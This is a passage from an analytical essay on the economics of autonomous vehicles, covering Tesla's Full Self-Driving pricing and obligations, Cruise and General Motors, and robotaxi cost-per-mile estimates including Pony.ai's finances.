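By then Mobileye had announced that it would not supply Tesla beyond the EyeQ3, the chip already in Tesla's cars. According to Consumer Reports, Mobileye would not say which side had ended the arrangement. Musk gave an engineering reason, saying that supporting hundreds of models from older carmakers slowed Mobileye down, while Tesla wanted full self-driving on a single platform (Korosec, 2016, *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*).

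Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's co-founder and chairman, talked about safety and reputation. He said more advanced automation required closer partnerships than carmakers and suppliers usually have, and he pointed to Mobileye's new project with BMW and Intel. In September, he told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety".

Tesla replied that Mobileye had criticised Autopilot's safety only after learning that Tesla was developing its own vision system. In Reuters' *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016), a Tesla spokeswoman said Mobileye had tried to make Tesla drop that work, pay more and use Mobileye's products in future cars.

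The next day, Mobileye gave its own version in a securities filing. It said it had objected to hands-free driving in May 2015 and that Musk had promised Shashua in person that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla launched hands-free features anyway. Reuters could not verify these conversations, and Mobileye offered no further evidence (*Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving*, 2016). But a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors, so the filing deserves more weight than a press comment.

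Mobileye objected to Tesla allowing hands-free driving without enough technical restrictions, not to hands-free driving in principle. Its 2014 prospectus said that two carmakers planned to launch hands-free driving with Mobileye's technology in 2016.

Both companies may have been telling the truth about their motives. Tesla had good reason to replace Mobileye because it wanted to control that work. Mobileye also had good reason to distance itself from Tesla, since it couldn't control how Tesla used its chip. Mobileye expected only about 1% of its 2016 revenue to come from Tesla, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2016), but another fatal crash could have damaged its standing with its other customers. Grossman and Hart's theory fits the dispute well. The contract left Tesla in charge of how drivers used Autopilot, so when the companies disagreed about it, Mobileye's main remaining option was to stop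 supplying future chips.

### A kit for other people's cars

Kyle Vogt, who had co-founded the video-streaming company Twitch, started Cruise in San Francisco in 2013 without Mobileye's carmaker customers or Tesla's factory. He knew that Google had far more money and still hadn't built a car that could drive everywhere by itself. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Kyle Vogt*, he said he had planned to start with the easier problem of highway driving, sell a product directly to motorists and spend the profits on developing driverless cars.

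Cruise's product was a kit that let an ordinary car steer, brake and keep its distance on the highway. The company first demonstrated it publicly in June 2014, on a disused Navy runway near San Francisco, according to Y Combinator's *For $10,000, your car can drive itself* (2014). Cruise started with two Audi models and charged $10,000, including installation. Vogt told IEEE Spectrum, in *Will Cruise Automation Let You Upgrade Your Dumb Car to Supersmart Status?*, that the car could drive hands-free at up to 80 miles an hour, with a human ready to take over. The kit would work only on roads that Cruise had already surveyed, which required hundreds of hours of driving and analysis.

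Cruise's kit cost more than 200 times as much as an average Mobileye chip, but Cruise was trying to supply much more of the system, and its price included the sensors and fitting. Even so, sales of the kit could not have paid for much research at first. According to Autoblog (2014), the starting price applied to the first 50 orders, which would have brought in $500,000 before Cruise paid for parts or labour.

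Cruise also misjudged how many car models it would have to support. Vogt had assumed that three models would cover about 80% of the San Francisco market. A survey of users showed that Cruise would need to support 20 to 50 models to sell a decent number of kits, and each would need its own hardware and ongoing maintenance. Mobileye also had to adapt its system to many models, but carmakers helped pay for that work and then bought chips for every car they fitted with the system. Tesla had only a few models and controlled them all.

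Cruise had a working prototype of the kit after about a year, but it dropped the product before launch and turned to driverless cars for cities. Vogt said investors had shown enough interest to let the company skip its first product. Venture capital funded the research that sales of the kit were supposed to pay for.

In the podcast, Vogt also described a liability problem. If a carmaker changed a car's software without telling Cruise, or the brakes intervened in a way Cruise hadn't expected, it would be unclear who was at fault for a crash. He admitted that he hadn't understood all of this when he started, and had learned some of it later inside a car company. The liability problem is a strong argument against kits, but it probably influenced the original decision less than his account might suggest.

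### What General Motors paid for Cruise

General Motors (GM) announced on 11 March 2016 that it was buying Cruise but didn't disclose the price. Primack and Korosec (2016), in *GM Buying Self-Driving Tech Startup for More Than $1 Billion*, reported a price of over $1 billion based on a source close to the deal, and many later accounts repeated that figure.

In July, GM's finance chief, Chuck Stevens, told investors that the company had paid $581 million in cash and shares. The higher figure came from a press report that GM never confirmed at the time. Primack (2016), in *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, thought the two figures differed because GM was defining the value of the deal very narrowly. Either was a large sum for a company that had raised only about $19 million in venture capital, according to Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Auto Startups Get a Closer Look After GM’s Latest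 $1 Billion Acquisition*.

GM had at first considered investing in Cruise, but it bought the whole company. Cruise now had an owner that designed the cars and could tell it when their software or brakes changed, which it had lacked as a kit maker. GM got an AI driver in development and engineers to work on it. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *General Motors Acquire Driverless Car Firm Cruise Automation* (2016) quotes Mark Reuss, a senior GM executive, calling Cruise's technology an advantage that nobody else in the industry could match.

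Common ownership also caused difficulties. Vogt said people at a carmaker were promoted for following procedures and finishing on time and within budget. Cruise rewarded its staff for trying ideas, even though about 90% of those ideas would fail. GM kept Cruise as an independent unit in San Francisco, which may have protected Cruise's way of working, but the two companies still had to agree on who would do what. Vogt said in 2019 that they had eventually learned to work together, though as a Cruise executive he had reason to present the merger as a success.

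### Two plans in October 2016

On 24 October 2016, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the company's first driverless cars would carry passengers who ordered a ride, within a limited area and at limited speeds. She said GM would own these early models itself because it was still learning.

A fleet would let GM decide where its cars went while its engineers were still finding the system's faults. It also suited the company's other investments, since GM had put $500 million into the ride-hailing company Lyft and was testing 30 self-driving Chevrolet Bolts in San Francisco and Scottsdale, Arizona (Korosec, 2016, *Tesla Versus GM*). GM continued to add driver assistance to the cars it sold to the public, so Barra was ruling out only the private sale of its first driverless models.

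Tesla had announced the opposite plan earlier that month. Every new Tesla would have hardware, including eight cameras and a computer 40 times as fast as the previous one, that Musk said would eventually let the car drive without human help. Buyers could order "Full Self-Driving Capability" with a new car, and Tesla would add the features through wireless updates as the software improved and regulators allowed it.

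Musk defended this approach on moral grounds, arguing that partial automation could already prevent deaths, so a company that held it back until it was perfect would be letting people die. This argument holds only if drivers are safer with the system than without it. Google's trial gave some reason to doubt that, although it did not measure crashes.

The plans also divided the cost differently. GM would pay for its fleet and years of testing, while Tesla's customers would pay for the cameras and computers in their cars. If the software took longer than expected, GM would have to keep funding a fleet that earned little or nothing. Tesla would have income from the start but would owe a growing number of customers a product that did not yet exist.

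## 2016–2024: Tesla sells self-driving software before it is finished

Tesla began selling Full Self-Driving Capability (FSD) in October 2016, but for years its customers received Level 2 driver assistance, which they had to supervise. Tesla gave a test version to a small group of customers in October 2020. In 2024 it stopped calling the software a beta and renamed it FSD (Supervised).

### A price that was supposed to keep rising

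Tesla first charged $3,000 for FSD on top of the price of Autopilot, according to Find My Electric, a website for people buying electric cars. In April 2019, after Tesla had made basic Autopilot standard on every car, FSD cost $5,000, according to Armstrong's *Tesla FSD Cost and Price Increase History*. *Elon Musk slashes price for Tesla's vaunted self-driving tech* (Hetzner, 2024) describes later price increases and cuts.

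| Date | One-off price in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $3,000 |
| April 2019 | $5,000 |
| Early October 2020 | $8,000 |
| Late October 2020 | $10,000 |
| August 2022 | $12,000 |
| September 2022 | $15,000 |
| September 2023 | $12,000 |
| April 2024 | $8,000 |

Musk urged customers to buy early because the price would rise as the software improved. In May 2020, he said FSD would probably be worth more than $100,000 once it could drive by itself with regulators' approval. By September 2022, the option cost about as much as a small hatchback (Fortune, 2022).

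Musk was trying to avoid the problem Coase described, in which buyers wait for a price cut, but he had announced only that prices would rise, without promising refunds if they fell. Someone who paid $15,000 in September 2022 could have bought the same option for $8,000 in April 2024. Hetzner says Tesla cut the price because demand was weak, as many customers had stopped believing Musk's yearly forecasts of a breakthrough. In March 2024, Tesla began requiring new owners to try FSD when they collected their cars.

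Tesla had also introduced a subscription in July 2021. It cost $199 a month until 2024, when Tesla halved the price to $99, according to InsideEVs. At that price, a subscriber would take almost seven years to spend the $8,000 that Tesla then charged to buy the software outright. A subscriber could also cancel if the software didn't improve. Tesla has since moved away from one-off sales, and its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions* lists the software at $99 a month.

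A subscription is also easier for Tesla to honour, because the customer pays for what the software can do that month. People who bought FSD outright in 2019 were paying for abilities it was supposed to gain later.

### Cash at once, revenue later

Tesla receives the full one-off price when it delivers the car, but under accounting rules it can't count all of that money as revenue straight away. According to *Revenue Recognition*, a note to Tesla's 2025 accounts, the company records FSD revenue when it delivers the features and spreads the revenue for maintaining them over time. Money not yet recorded as revenue appears on its balance sheet as deferred revenue, a liability for work Tesla still owes its customers.

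Suppose a customer pays $10,000, and Tesla assigns $6,000 of this to features that already work, $3,000 to features it has yet to deliver and $1,000 to maintenance. Tesla would record the $6,000 as revenue on delivery, spread the $1,000 over the years it expects the customer to keep the car, and record the $3,000 only when it delivers the missing features. It can spend the whole $10,000 in the meantime.

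Tesla's deferred revenue from car sales was $3.54 billion at the end of 2023 and $3.60 billion a year later. During 2024, Tesla added $1.34 billion and recognised $1.19 billion, and small adjustments account for the rest of the change. These figures cover FSD as well as internet connectivity, free charging and general software updates. Tesla doesn't report FSD's share, so the balance is an upper limit on unearned FSD revenue.

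The early payments helped Tesla, but it did not depend on them. Tesla (2024) reported $3.61 billion of this deferred revenue at the end of September 2024. That was more than the $3.26 billion it spent on research and development in the first nine months of the year, but only about a tenth of its $33.6 billion in cash and short-term investments.

The delay can also make a quarter's profits look better or worse than current sales would suggest. In the third quarter of 2024, Tesla recognised $326 million of FSD revenue for the Cybertruck, its pickup, and for features such as Actually Smart Summon. Its gross margin on cars that quarter was 20.1%, up from 18.7% a year earlier. Without the $326 million, and assuming it came with no extra costs, the margin would have been about 18.8%, almost the same as the year before.

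Deferred revenue is a poor measure of how much customers are still waiting for, because Tesla recognises revenue as it delivers supervised features. It may therefore have recognised most of what a customer paid even though the car still can't drive without supervision.

### Who pays for the hardware and the depots

One advantage of selling FSD this way was that Tesla's customers paid for the cars. FSD also used the same cameras and sensors as Tesla's other safety features, as *Tesla Slashes Full Self-Driving Cost by a Third* explains, so Tesla could switch it on in many existing cars with a software update.

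But Tesla also put hardware into cars whose owners never bought FSD. In the third quarter of 2025, the owners of only about 12% of its fleet had paid for the software, according to VectorShift's summary of Tesla's earnings call. If each had paid $8,000, FSD would have brought in an average of $960 per car across the fleet. Any hardware that Tesla fitted only for FSD had to cost less than that, unless Tesla could recover the difference in the price of the car.

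Owners also parked, charged, cleaned and insured their own cars, which a taxi company has to do for its fleet, and they supervised the software without pay. This saved Tesla a great deal of capital, but it worked because the customers were driving themselves. A robotaxi service would still need depots and remote assistance.

### What supervised miles can prove

Tesla's customers had driven more than three billion miles with FSD by January 2025, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q4 2024 Update*. A fleet that drives this much encounters rare events more often. An event that happens once in ten million miles would occur about 300 times in three billion miles. A taxi company with 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would see it about five times a year.

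Proving that a car is safe without a driver is harder. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that driverless cars have at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If their true rate were exactly that high, they would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A developer whose cars did so would therefore have fairly strong evidence that they met the standard.

Tesla's supervised total is ten times that distance, but the crash rate over those miles measures how well the software and the human drive together. If FSD users had 300 serious crashes in three billion miles, the software could be making a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles, with drivers catching 99% of them. It could also be making one every million miles, with drivers catching 90%. Without the drivers, there would be 30,000 crashes in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

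Tesla can learn more by studying the moments when drivers take over. It could simulate what the car would have done next and estimate how many crashes the drivers prevented. But drivers also take over because the car is too slow or in the wrong lane, and a simulation relies on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

Drivers can also use FSD mainly on roads where they trust it, which makes its record look better than it would if they used it on every trip. Each major update changes the software, so miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. A human driver takes over when the system fails, so supervised driving gives little evidence of whether the car could stop safely by itself, as a Level 4 system must.

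On a 2026 earnings call transcribed by Equibles, Tesla's management described version 14 of FSD as already significantly safer than a human. If that comparison rests on supervised miles, it credits the software with avoiding crashes that human drivers prevented. Three billion miles are valuable for training an AI driver and finding its weaknesses, but Tesla would still need a long record of unsupervised driving to support that claim.

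### The promise that owners would earn fares

Musk's plans for customers' cars went well beyond driver assistance. In 2019, he promised that a fleet of robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, according to ABC News' *Tesla cuts the price of its "Full Self Driving" system*. For years, Tesla also told FSD buyers that their cars could earn them money by carrying passengers.

This was a much more valuable product than help on the motorway. A car that earned its owner $20,000 a year after expenses would bring in $100,000 in five years, roughly the value Musk had in mind in 2020. FSD cost $8,000 early that October, so a buyer who cared only about driverless operation needed an 8% chance of getting something worth $100,000 to break even on average, or a 15% chance at a price of $15,000.

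But FSD might not have been worth $100,000 to each owner even if it had worked. If hundreds of thousands of people could send their cars out to earn fares, they would compete with one another, as Arrow's licensees do, and drive fares down. If Tesla took a share of each fare, much of the profit would go to Tesla, and the owners might earn little more than the cost of running their cars.

No such fleet appeared in 2020. In April 2024, ABC News reported that the promised robotaxis had not arrived and that drivers still had to supervise FSD. Tesla later started its own taxi service, but ordinary owners still could not use their cars as robotaxis. *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* (Dow, 2026) reported that Tesla was looking for fleet buyers who wanted to build a robotaxi network, while the FSD owners it had promised an income were still excluded.

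Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in October 2026 that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in about the second quarter of 2027. That would be more than ten years after Tesla started charging for it.

### Four million cars with the wrong computer

Tesla couldn't upgrade a car's computer wirelessly. In 2019 it introduced a new computer, Hardware 3, and fitted it to about four million cars over the next few years. Musk assured buyers that their cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves, but Tesla didn't yet know how much computing power the finished software would require.

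On an earnings call in April 2026, Musk acknowledged that Hardware 3 was not good enough for unsupervised driving. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that both the cameras and the computers fell short, and that the possible fixes would probably be expensive. Owners wanted to know whether they would get a free upgrade. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that shareholders voted a question about this into fifth place before the October earnings call, but Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions.

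Until Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, the company had said that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected. At the meeting, Musk said that Hardware 3 also had what looked like a hardware defect. 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) reports that he blamed another company's design, which Tesla had used in the chip's network controller. He didn't name the company or say when Tesla had discovered the fault.

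The defect limits memory bandwidth, which is how fast the computer can move data between its memory and its processor. Musk said Hardware 3 had only about an eighth of the bandwidth of its successor, AI4, instead of the third Tesla had planned. Tesla's published figures were 68 gigabytes a second for each Hardware 3 chip and 224 for AI4. An eighth of 224 is 28, so Hardware 3 would have about 41% of the bandwidth Tesla had advertised.

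Bandwidth limits the size of the neural network a car can run, because the computer has to read the network's stored values from memory as it works. Suppose the car runs a network 20 times a second and reads all of the values each time. At 28 gigabytes a second, the network can be no larger than 1.4 gigabytes. At 68 gigabytes a second the limit is 3.4 gigabytes, and at 224 it is 11.2. Engineers can shrink a network to fit, but it may lose some of its ability. Hardware 3 cars run a reduced version of the software called FSD v14 Lite, while AI4 cars now run version 15.

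The defect is probably only part of the explanation. AI4 has eight times the effective bandwidth of Hardware 3, but customers with AI4 cars still have to supervise FSD. A Hardware 3 computer that worked as planned would have been better, but there is no good evidence that it would have been enough for unsupervised driving.

Tesla had earlier said it might replace the computers. At the December meeting, Musk instead said that Hardware 3 customers who had bought FSD could transfer it if they bought a new Tesla, and would get a discount on the car. According to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), he didn't say how large the discount would be or when it would start.

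WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 Hardware 3 owners bought FSD. If each paid between $5,000 and $15,000, full refunds would cost Tesla between $1.5 billion and $4.5 billion. The upper figure exceeds Tesla's total deferred revenue from car sales at the end of 2025, $3.87 billion. Replacing the computers might cost less, but Tesla would need a board that fitted the old cars and enough mechanics to install it. The new computer would also have to be powerful enough, or Tesla would face the same problem again.

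A taxi operator may also find that its cars' computers are too weak, but it owns the cars, so it can choose which to upgrade and which to retire. Its passengers have paid only for the rides they took. Tesla's obligation grew with every sale of FSD, and it couldn't settle it by scrapping the old cars.

### Lawsuits and the name

In September 2022, well before Musk admitted the problem with Hardware 3, customers filed a proposed class action against Tesla in California, a case in which a few people sue on behalf of many. In March 2023, they asked the court to stop Tesla from selling FSD and from using the name "Full Self-Driving Capability". According to Tesla, the judge refused that request in September 2023, sent four of the five plaintiffs to private arbitration and dismissed the fifth plaintiff's claims, but let him amend and refile them.

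The case survived, and in 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of California buyers to sue Tesla together. She found that they had probably seen a statement on Tesla's website that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. An appeals court overturned her order on 16 October 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the appeals judges saw too many differences in what buyers had read before they paid.

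The appeals court's ruling makes it harder for buyers to get their money back, though the court did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone and the case is still open. Someone who paid $8,000 could easily spend more than that on a lawyer, so many people will sue only if they can share the cost. Unless customers can enforce a promise about future software, it doesn't protect them as a warranty would.

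Investors have had little success suing Tesla either. Shareholders sued the company and Musk in February 2023 over their statements about Autopilot and FSD. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024 but allowed the shareholders to refile.

Customers have also organised outside the United States. In Australia, owners of the Model 3 and Model Y have sued over Tesla's claims about self-driving and battery range, and over cars braking suddenly for no reason. *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (Levine, 2025) lists the case as active in August 2026, with no settlement. A Dutch-based campaign for Hardware 3 owners had about 9,500 verified members from 42 countries by December, who want refunds for FSD and compensation for the lost value of their cars. Musk's remarks about a defect may help them, because a court may treat a faulty part differently from an honest mistake about how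 much computing power a car would need.

Tesla added "Supervised" to the software's name in 2024, which made it clear to new customers that they still had to watch the road but did nothing for people who had already paid for more. In October 2026, Claims Journal reported that Tesla had dropped its "self-driving" branding in Europe to satisfy regulators there.

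## 2017–2026: what a driverless taxi mile costs

Tesla's customers bought their own cars, but a robotaxi operator has to pay for its fleet and earns money only when a passenger is on board. Its most important figure is the cost of each mile a passenger pays for.

### The cost of a paid mile

Robotaxis drive some miles empty, on their way to passengers, chargers and depots. The fares from paid miles have to cover these empty miles too:

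Cost per paid mile = (vehicle + energy + maintenance + cleaning + insurance + remote assistance, all per mile driven) ÷ share of miles that passengers pay for

The vehicle cost per mile is the price of the car divided by the miles it lasts. The remote assistance cost per mile is a worker's hourly pay divided by the total miles driven in an hour by the cars that worker assists.

Two hypothetical types of robotaxi operate in an American city. Each car lasts 250,000 miles and averages 12 miles an hour while in service, and passengers pay for 60% of those miles. Energy, maintenance, cleaning and insurance cost 35 cents a mile, and remote workers cost $30 an hour. The first type costs $100,000 per car and needs one remote worker for every five cars, while the second costs $30,000 and needs one for every 30.

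| | $100,000 taxi, one worker per 5 cars | $30,000 taxi, one worker per 30 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, per mile driven | $0.40 | $0.12 |
| Energy, maintenance, cleaning and insurance | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| Remote assistance | $0.50 | $0.08 |
| Total per mile driven | $1.25 | $0.55 |
| Cost per paid mile | $2.08 | $0.92 |

For the $100,000 taxi, remote staffing makes the biggest difference. Assigning each remote worker 30 cars instead of five would save 69 cents per paid mile. Cutting the car's price to $30,000 would save 47 cents, and raising the paid share of miles to 70% would save 30 cents.

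For the $30,000 taxi, doubling the number of cars per worker again, to 60, would save only 7 cents per paid mile. Ordinary running costs now make up almost two-thirds of the total, and better driving software does little to reduce the cost of electricity, tyres or cleaning.

The formula leaves out interest, which adds more to each mile the fewer hours a day the car is in service. Suppose the operator borrows $100,000 at 8% to buy a car and owes half of that on average, so it pays $4,000 a year in interest. A car in service for 16 hours a day drives about 70,000 miles a year, so interest adds 6 cents a mile, compared with 15 cents for a car in service for six hours a day.

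The formula also excludes research, because driving another mile doesn't require more of it. If a company with 100 taxis and a large laboratory included research, its cost per mile would be very high and wouldn't help much in deciding whether to buy a 101st taxi. But fares or licence fees eventually have to pay for the laboratory too.

### Why early estimates disagreed

*Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services* (Bösch, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared the cost structures of driverless taxis, private cars and public transport. It concluded that public transport would remain cheaper in dense cities, even if strangers shared the taxis, because so many people travel along the same routes. Where operators can't fill large vehicles, shared cars would serve passengers more efficiently. According to Urbanism Next's summary of the study, private cars remained the most cost-effective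 immediate option for most people.

*Autonomous taxis & public health* (Nunes and Hernandez, 2020) argued that driverless taxis could reduce road deaths and air pollution, but that people would adopt them widely only if the price was competitive. *Study Says Autonomous Taxis Will Cost Users More Than Car Ownership* (The Truth About Cars, 2020) reported an estimate for San Francisco of at least $1.58 a mile for a robotaxi. A thrifty owner of a used car there would spend 52 cents a mile, including finance, licensing, insurance, maintenance and fuel.

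Other estimates were much lower. In testimony for the US House transportation committee, Larco cited a range of 50 cents to $1 per vehicle-mile for shared driverless cars. In January 2021, Waymo put its operating cost at about 30 cents a mile.

These figures disagree partly because they count different miles. Larco's range is per vehicle-mile, which includes miles driven empty. If passengers pay for 60% of the miles, the range becomes 83 cents to $1.67 per paid mile, and the San Francisco estimate falls within it.

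Waymo's 30-cent figure excluded fleet technicians and customer support. It may also have excluded the car, which Waymo said cost about $180,000. Over 250,000 miles, a car at that price would add 72 cents to each mile driven. The total would be $1.70 per paid mile, excluding remote staff.

The optimists and pessimists also compared driverless taxis with different alternatives. Larco noted that shared driverless cars would cost considerably less than taxis and ride-hailing, but substantially more than driving one's own car. Car owners drive themselves, and their cars rarely travel empty. Even a ride in the $30,000 taxi, at 92 cents per paid mile, would cost far more than driving the used car in the San Francisco estimate.

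R Street Institute's *Road safety, health inequity and the imminence of autonomous vehicles* argues that riders are unlikely to save much because regulation requires human oversight however automated the car is. The cost of that oversight depends on how many cars each worker can supervise. In the worked examples, remote staff cost 83 cents per paid mile with five cars per worker and 14 cents with 30.

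The institute thought sharing rides was a better way to cut the price. Two passengers who travelled the whole way together in the $30,000 taxi could cover its cost by paying 46 cents a mile each, less than the cost of the used car. They would pay more if the taxi made a detour to collect one of them.

### Cheaper cars and fewer staff

Vehicle costs have fallen sharply since those estimates. Darden puts the cost of a Waymo car in 2021 at $130,000 to $150,000, somewhat below Waymo's own figure. The IEA's more recent estimate is around $70,000. Spread over 250,000 miles, the vehicle cost falls from at least 52 cents a mile to about 28 cents.

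Chinese companies have cut vehicle costs further. In 2024, Baidu, the search company that runs the Apollo Go taxi service, introduced a robotaxi that it could produce for under $30,000, about the price Tesla later set for the Cybercab.

Pony.ai cut the cost of the parts in its driving kit by 70% in its seventh generation of robotaxis. *Pony AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi City-wide UE Breakeven* (2025), the company's results for the third quarter of 2025, announced a further 20% reduction for kits made in 2026. Together, these cuts bring the kit's parts cost to 24% of the sixth generation's, but they don't apply to the rest of the car.

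Insurance has also become cheaper. Pony.ai's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its results for the third quarter of 2026, put the premium for one of its newest taxis at about 40% of that for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% a year earlier. Insurers lose money if they underestimate risk, so the lower premium is outside evidence that the cars cause fewer or cheaper claims, although Pony.ai chose which figures to publish.

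Staffing figures are harder to interpret. On Pony.ai's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief technology officer Lou Tiancheng said the company needed three people to keep 100 robotaxis running each day, while 100 ordinary taxis need 100 drivers. As 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026) points out, the company hasn't fully explained whether the three include remote assistants, engineers or head-office staff.

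They probably don't include everyone. In late 2025, Pony.ai was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 cars, or 3.3 per 100. At that ratio, remote assistance alone would take more than three people. Lou said the ratio had since improved significantly but gave no new figure.

It also matters whether Lou was counting employees or people on duty. A service that runs day and night has to fill each post for 168 hours a week, which takes just over four full-time employees. Three people on duty at all times would mean about 13 on the payroll.

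虎嗅网 reports that Pony.ai had 481 operations employees at the end of 2025. Its fleet grew from 961 robotaxis in late November to more than 1,400 by the following March, so it had roughly 34 to 50 operations employees per 100 robotaxis, far more than three. Some of them presumably worked on its lorries or on opening new cities, and the ratio should fall as the fleet grows. Still, three per 100 is best read as the staffing of a mature city, with daily operations defined narrowly.

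### What passengers pay

The $100,000 robotaxi, which costs $2.08 per paid mile, can make money in one city and lose it in another. Suppose UberX charges $2 a mile in both San Francisco and Los Angeles. Based on Uber's estimates of how robotaxi fares compare with UberX fares, the taxi could charge $2.30 a mile in San Francisco and make 22 cents, but only $1.60 in Los Angeles, where it would lose 48 cents. The $30,000 taxi would make money in both cities.

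The higher fares in San Francisco may not last. A company with few cars can serve only the riders who most want to travel without a driver. As it adds cars, it has to attract people who would happily take an Uber, and competitors with their own AI drivers will put more pressure on fares.

Low fares don't prove that costs are low either, because a company trying to win customers may charge less than a ride costs to provide. In July 2024, Apollo Go's base fares in Wuhan, China, started at 4 yuan, while a taxi with a driver cost 18 yuan.

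Fares in China are low by American standards. In November 2025, Pony.ai's newest cars in Guangzhou averaged 23 rides a day. AllMind's *Is There a Path for Pony AI to Achieve Profitability?* gives their net revenue as 299 yuan (about $42) per car per day, which works out to 13 yuan (less than $2) a ride.

A car that earned 299 yuan every day for six years would take in about $92,000, so the business is possible only if the car costs less than that. A Waymo car at its 2021 price could not have paid for itself in Guangzhou even if electricity, repairs and staff had been free.

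### Taxis that cover their own costs

Pony.ai announced in November 2025 that its newest taxis in Guangzhou had broken even per vehicle. Shenzhen followed in February 2026, when daily revenue there was 338 yuan per car, according to AllMind. *Pony.ai Reports 160% Year Over Year Revenue Growth in Robotaxi Services* (2026) gives a higher figure, 394 yuan from 25 rides, but that was the best single day.

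According to 虎嗅网, Pony.ai's calculation includes depreciation of the car and driving kit, charging, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground staff. This covers most of the formula above. The calculation excludes head-office research, the cost of launching in a new city and overseas expansion.

The Guangzhou result is a two-week average from soon after the new cars entered service, when curiosity may have temporarily increased demand. It also depends on how long the cars last. Pony.ai spreads their cost over six years. Lou says a typical ride-hailing car drives about 300 kilometres a day, which adds up to more than 400,000 miles in six years. If Pony.ai's cars drove that far each day but lasted only 250,000 miles, they would wear out in under four years, and the daily vehicle cost would be over 60% higher than the company assumes.

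If they drove 300 kilometres a day, the Guangzhou cars would have earned about 23 cents a mile, less than half the per-mile cost of running the $30,000 taxi in the American example. Cheaper labour and equipment could explain much of the gap. The cars may also have driven less than that, which would raise their earnings per mile.

Pony.ai as a whole still loses money. In the third quarter of 2026, it made a gross profit of $7.9 million and had operating expenses of $76.6 million, so it lost $68.7 million on operations. 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026) puts research spending at $60.1 million of those expenses. Some of that research was for lorries, but divided among the 2,768 robotaxis the company had at the end of the quarter, the research spending comes to about $236 per car per day, roughly five times what a car in Guangzhou or Shenzhen took in fares.

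A larger fleet would spread this cost over more taxis. Research spending barely changed from a year earlier, while robotaxi revenue rose from $6.7 million to $17.8 million. But if each taxi made $10 a day after its own costs, Pony.ai would need about 83,000 of them, 30 times as many as it has, to cover its current operating expenses from taxis alone. At $30 a day, it would need about 28,000.

Robotaxi revenue is also a poor guide to fares, because it includes revenue from cars that Pony.ai delivers to partners. 凤凰网 notes that the company didn't publish the split. If all 2,768 cars had each earned 338 yuan every day of the quarter, fares would have come to about $12.8 million. The remaining $5 million of robotaxi revenue probably came mostly from deliveries to partners, unless daily takings had risen sharply since February. Pony.ai did say its fare income had grown almost fivefold in a year.

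There is less information about its Chinese competitors. WeRide, which had more than 1,800 robotaxis by the end of July 2026, increased its revenue by 88% to 322 million yuan in the third quarter but made a loss, according to 刘. That revenue also includes driver-assistance work, so we can't tell from it whether WeRide's taxis cover their costs.

Baidu aimed to break even on its taxis in Wuhan by the end of 2024. By October 2026, its Apollo Go service operated in 30 cities, and driverless orders in Shenzhen had risen by about 170% in one quarter. As 虎嗅网 observes, having more orders and cities doesn't mean a company is more profitable than its rivals. To compare Apollo Go's profitability with Pony.ai's, an outsider would need Apollo Go's revenue per car, vehicle and staff costs, and spending on discounts.

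### When running the taxis earns more than a licence

Cheap cars and high fares help robotaxis make money, but they don't determine whether the developer or a partner should run the service. As in the example of the inventor and the specialist, the developer earns more from licensing than from running the service itself when the partner can lower the cost of a ride by more than the profit the partner keeps on it. Research costs don't affect this comparison, because the developer pays them in both cases.

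A partner can often help most by raising the share of miles that passengers pay for. If the developer of the $30,000 taxi entered a city where few people had its app, passengers might pay for only 45% of the taxi's miles, and each paid mile would cost $1.23. A ride-hailing company with many customers might raise the share to 70%, which would cut the cost to 79 cents. If the partner kept 20% of a $1.50 fare, or 30 cents, the developer would still gain 14 cents per paid mile. But if the developer could already fill 60% of the miles itself, the partner would save it only 13 cents per paid mile and still take 30 cents.

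The cost of capital matters more when cars are expensive. Suppose capital costs a developer 15% a year and a fleet company 6%. If half the car's price is outstanding on average and the car drives 70,000 miles a year, the fleet company's advantage is about 11 cents per paid mile on a $100,000 car, but only 3 cents on a $30,000 car. Cheaper vehicles therefore make it easier for developers to run their own taxis, as long as they can raise the money at all.

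Remote assistance may not favour either business model. Remote assistants need to understand the AI driver, so a developer may have to provide them even if it licenses the technology to a partner. If it needs one assistant for every five cars, it will have to recover that cost through the licence fee, and the partner's savings from cheap depots may not offset it.

Pony.ai's plans roughly follow this pattern. It pays for its own fleet in the main Chinese cities, where it has customers and depots, and in many other places it relies on partners for money and local operations. Most of its income from those partners has so far come from delivering cars, while licence fees and shares of fares are supposed to follow. Repeat orders would be better evidence than Pony.ai's own breakeven figures, because a partner that had paid for the first cars would know whether they had covered their costs.

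## 2016–2026: Cruise builds a taxi service and General Motors closes it

Cruise had dropped its kit for motorists by the time GM bought it in 2016. It then developed an AI driver for its own taxis, which passengers ordered through its app. GM invested more than $10 billion in the taxi business before closing it in December 2024.

### Billions before the first fare

GM did not carry the whole cost alone. The Japanese investor SoftBank, Honda and Microsoft all bought shares in Cruise.

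| Date | Investment |
|---|---|
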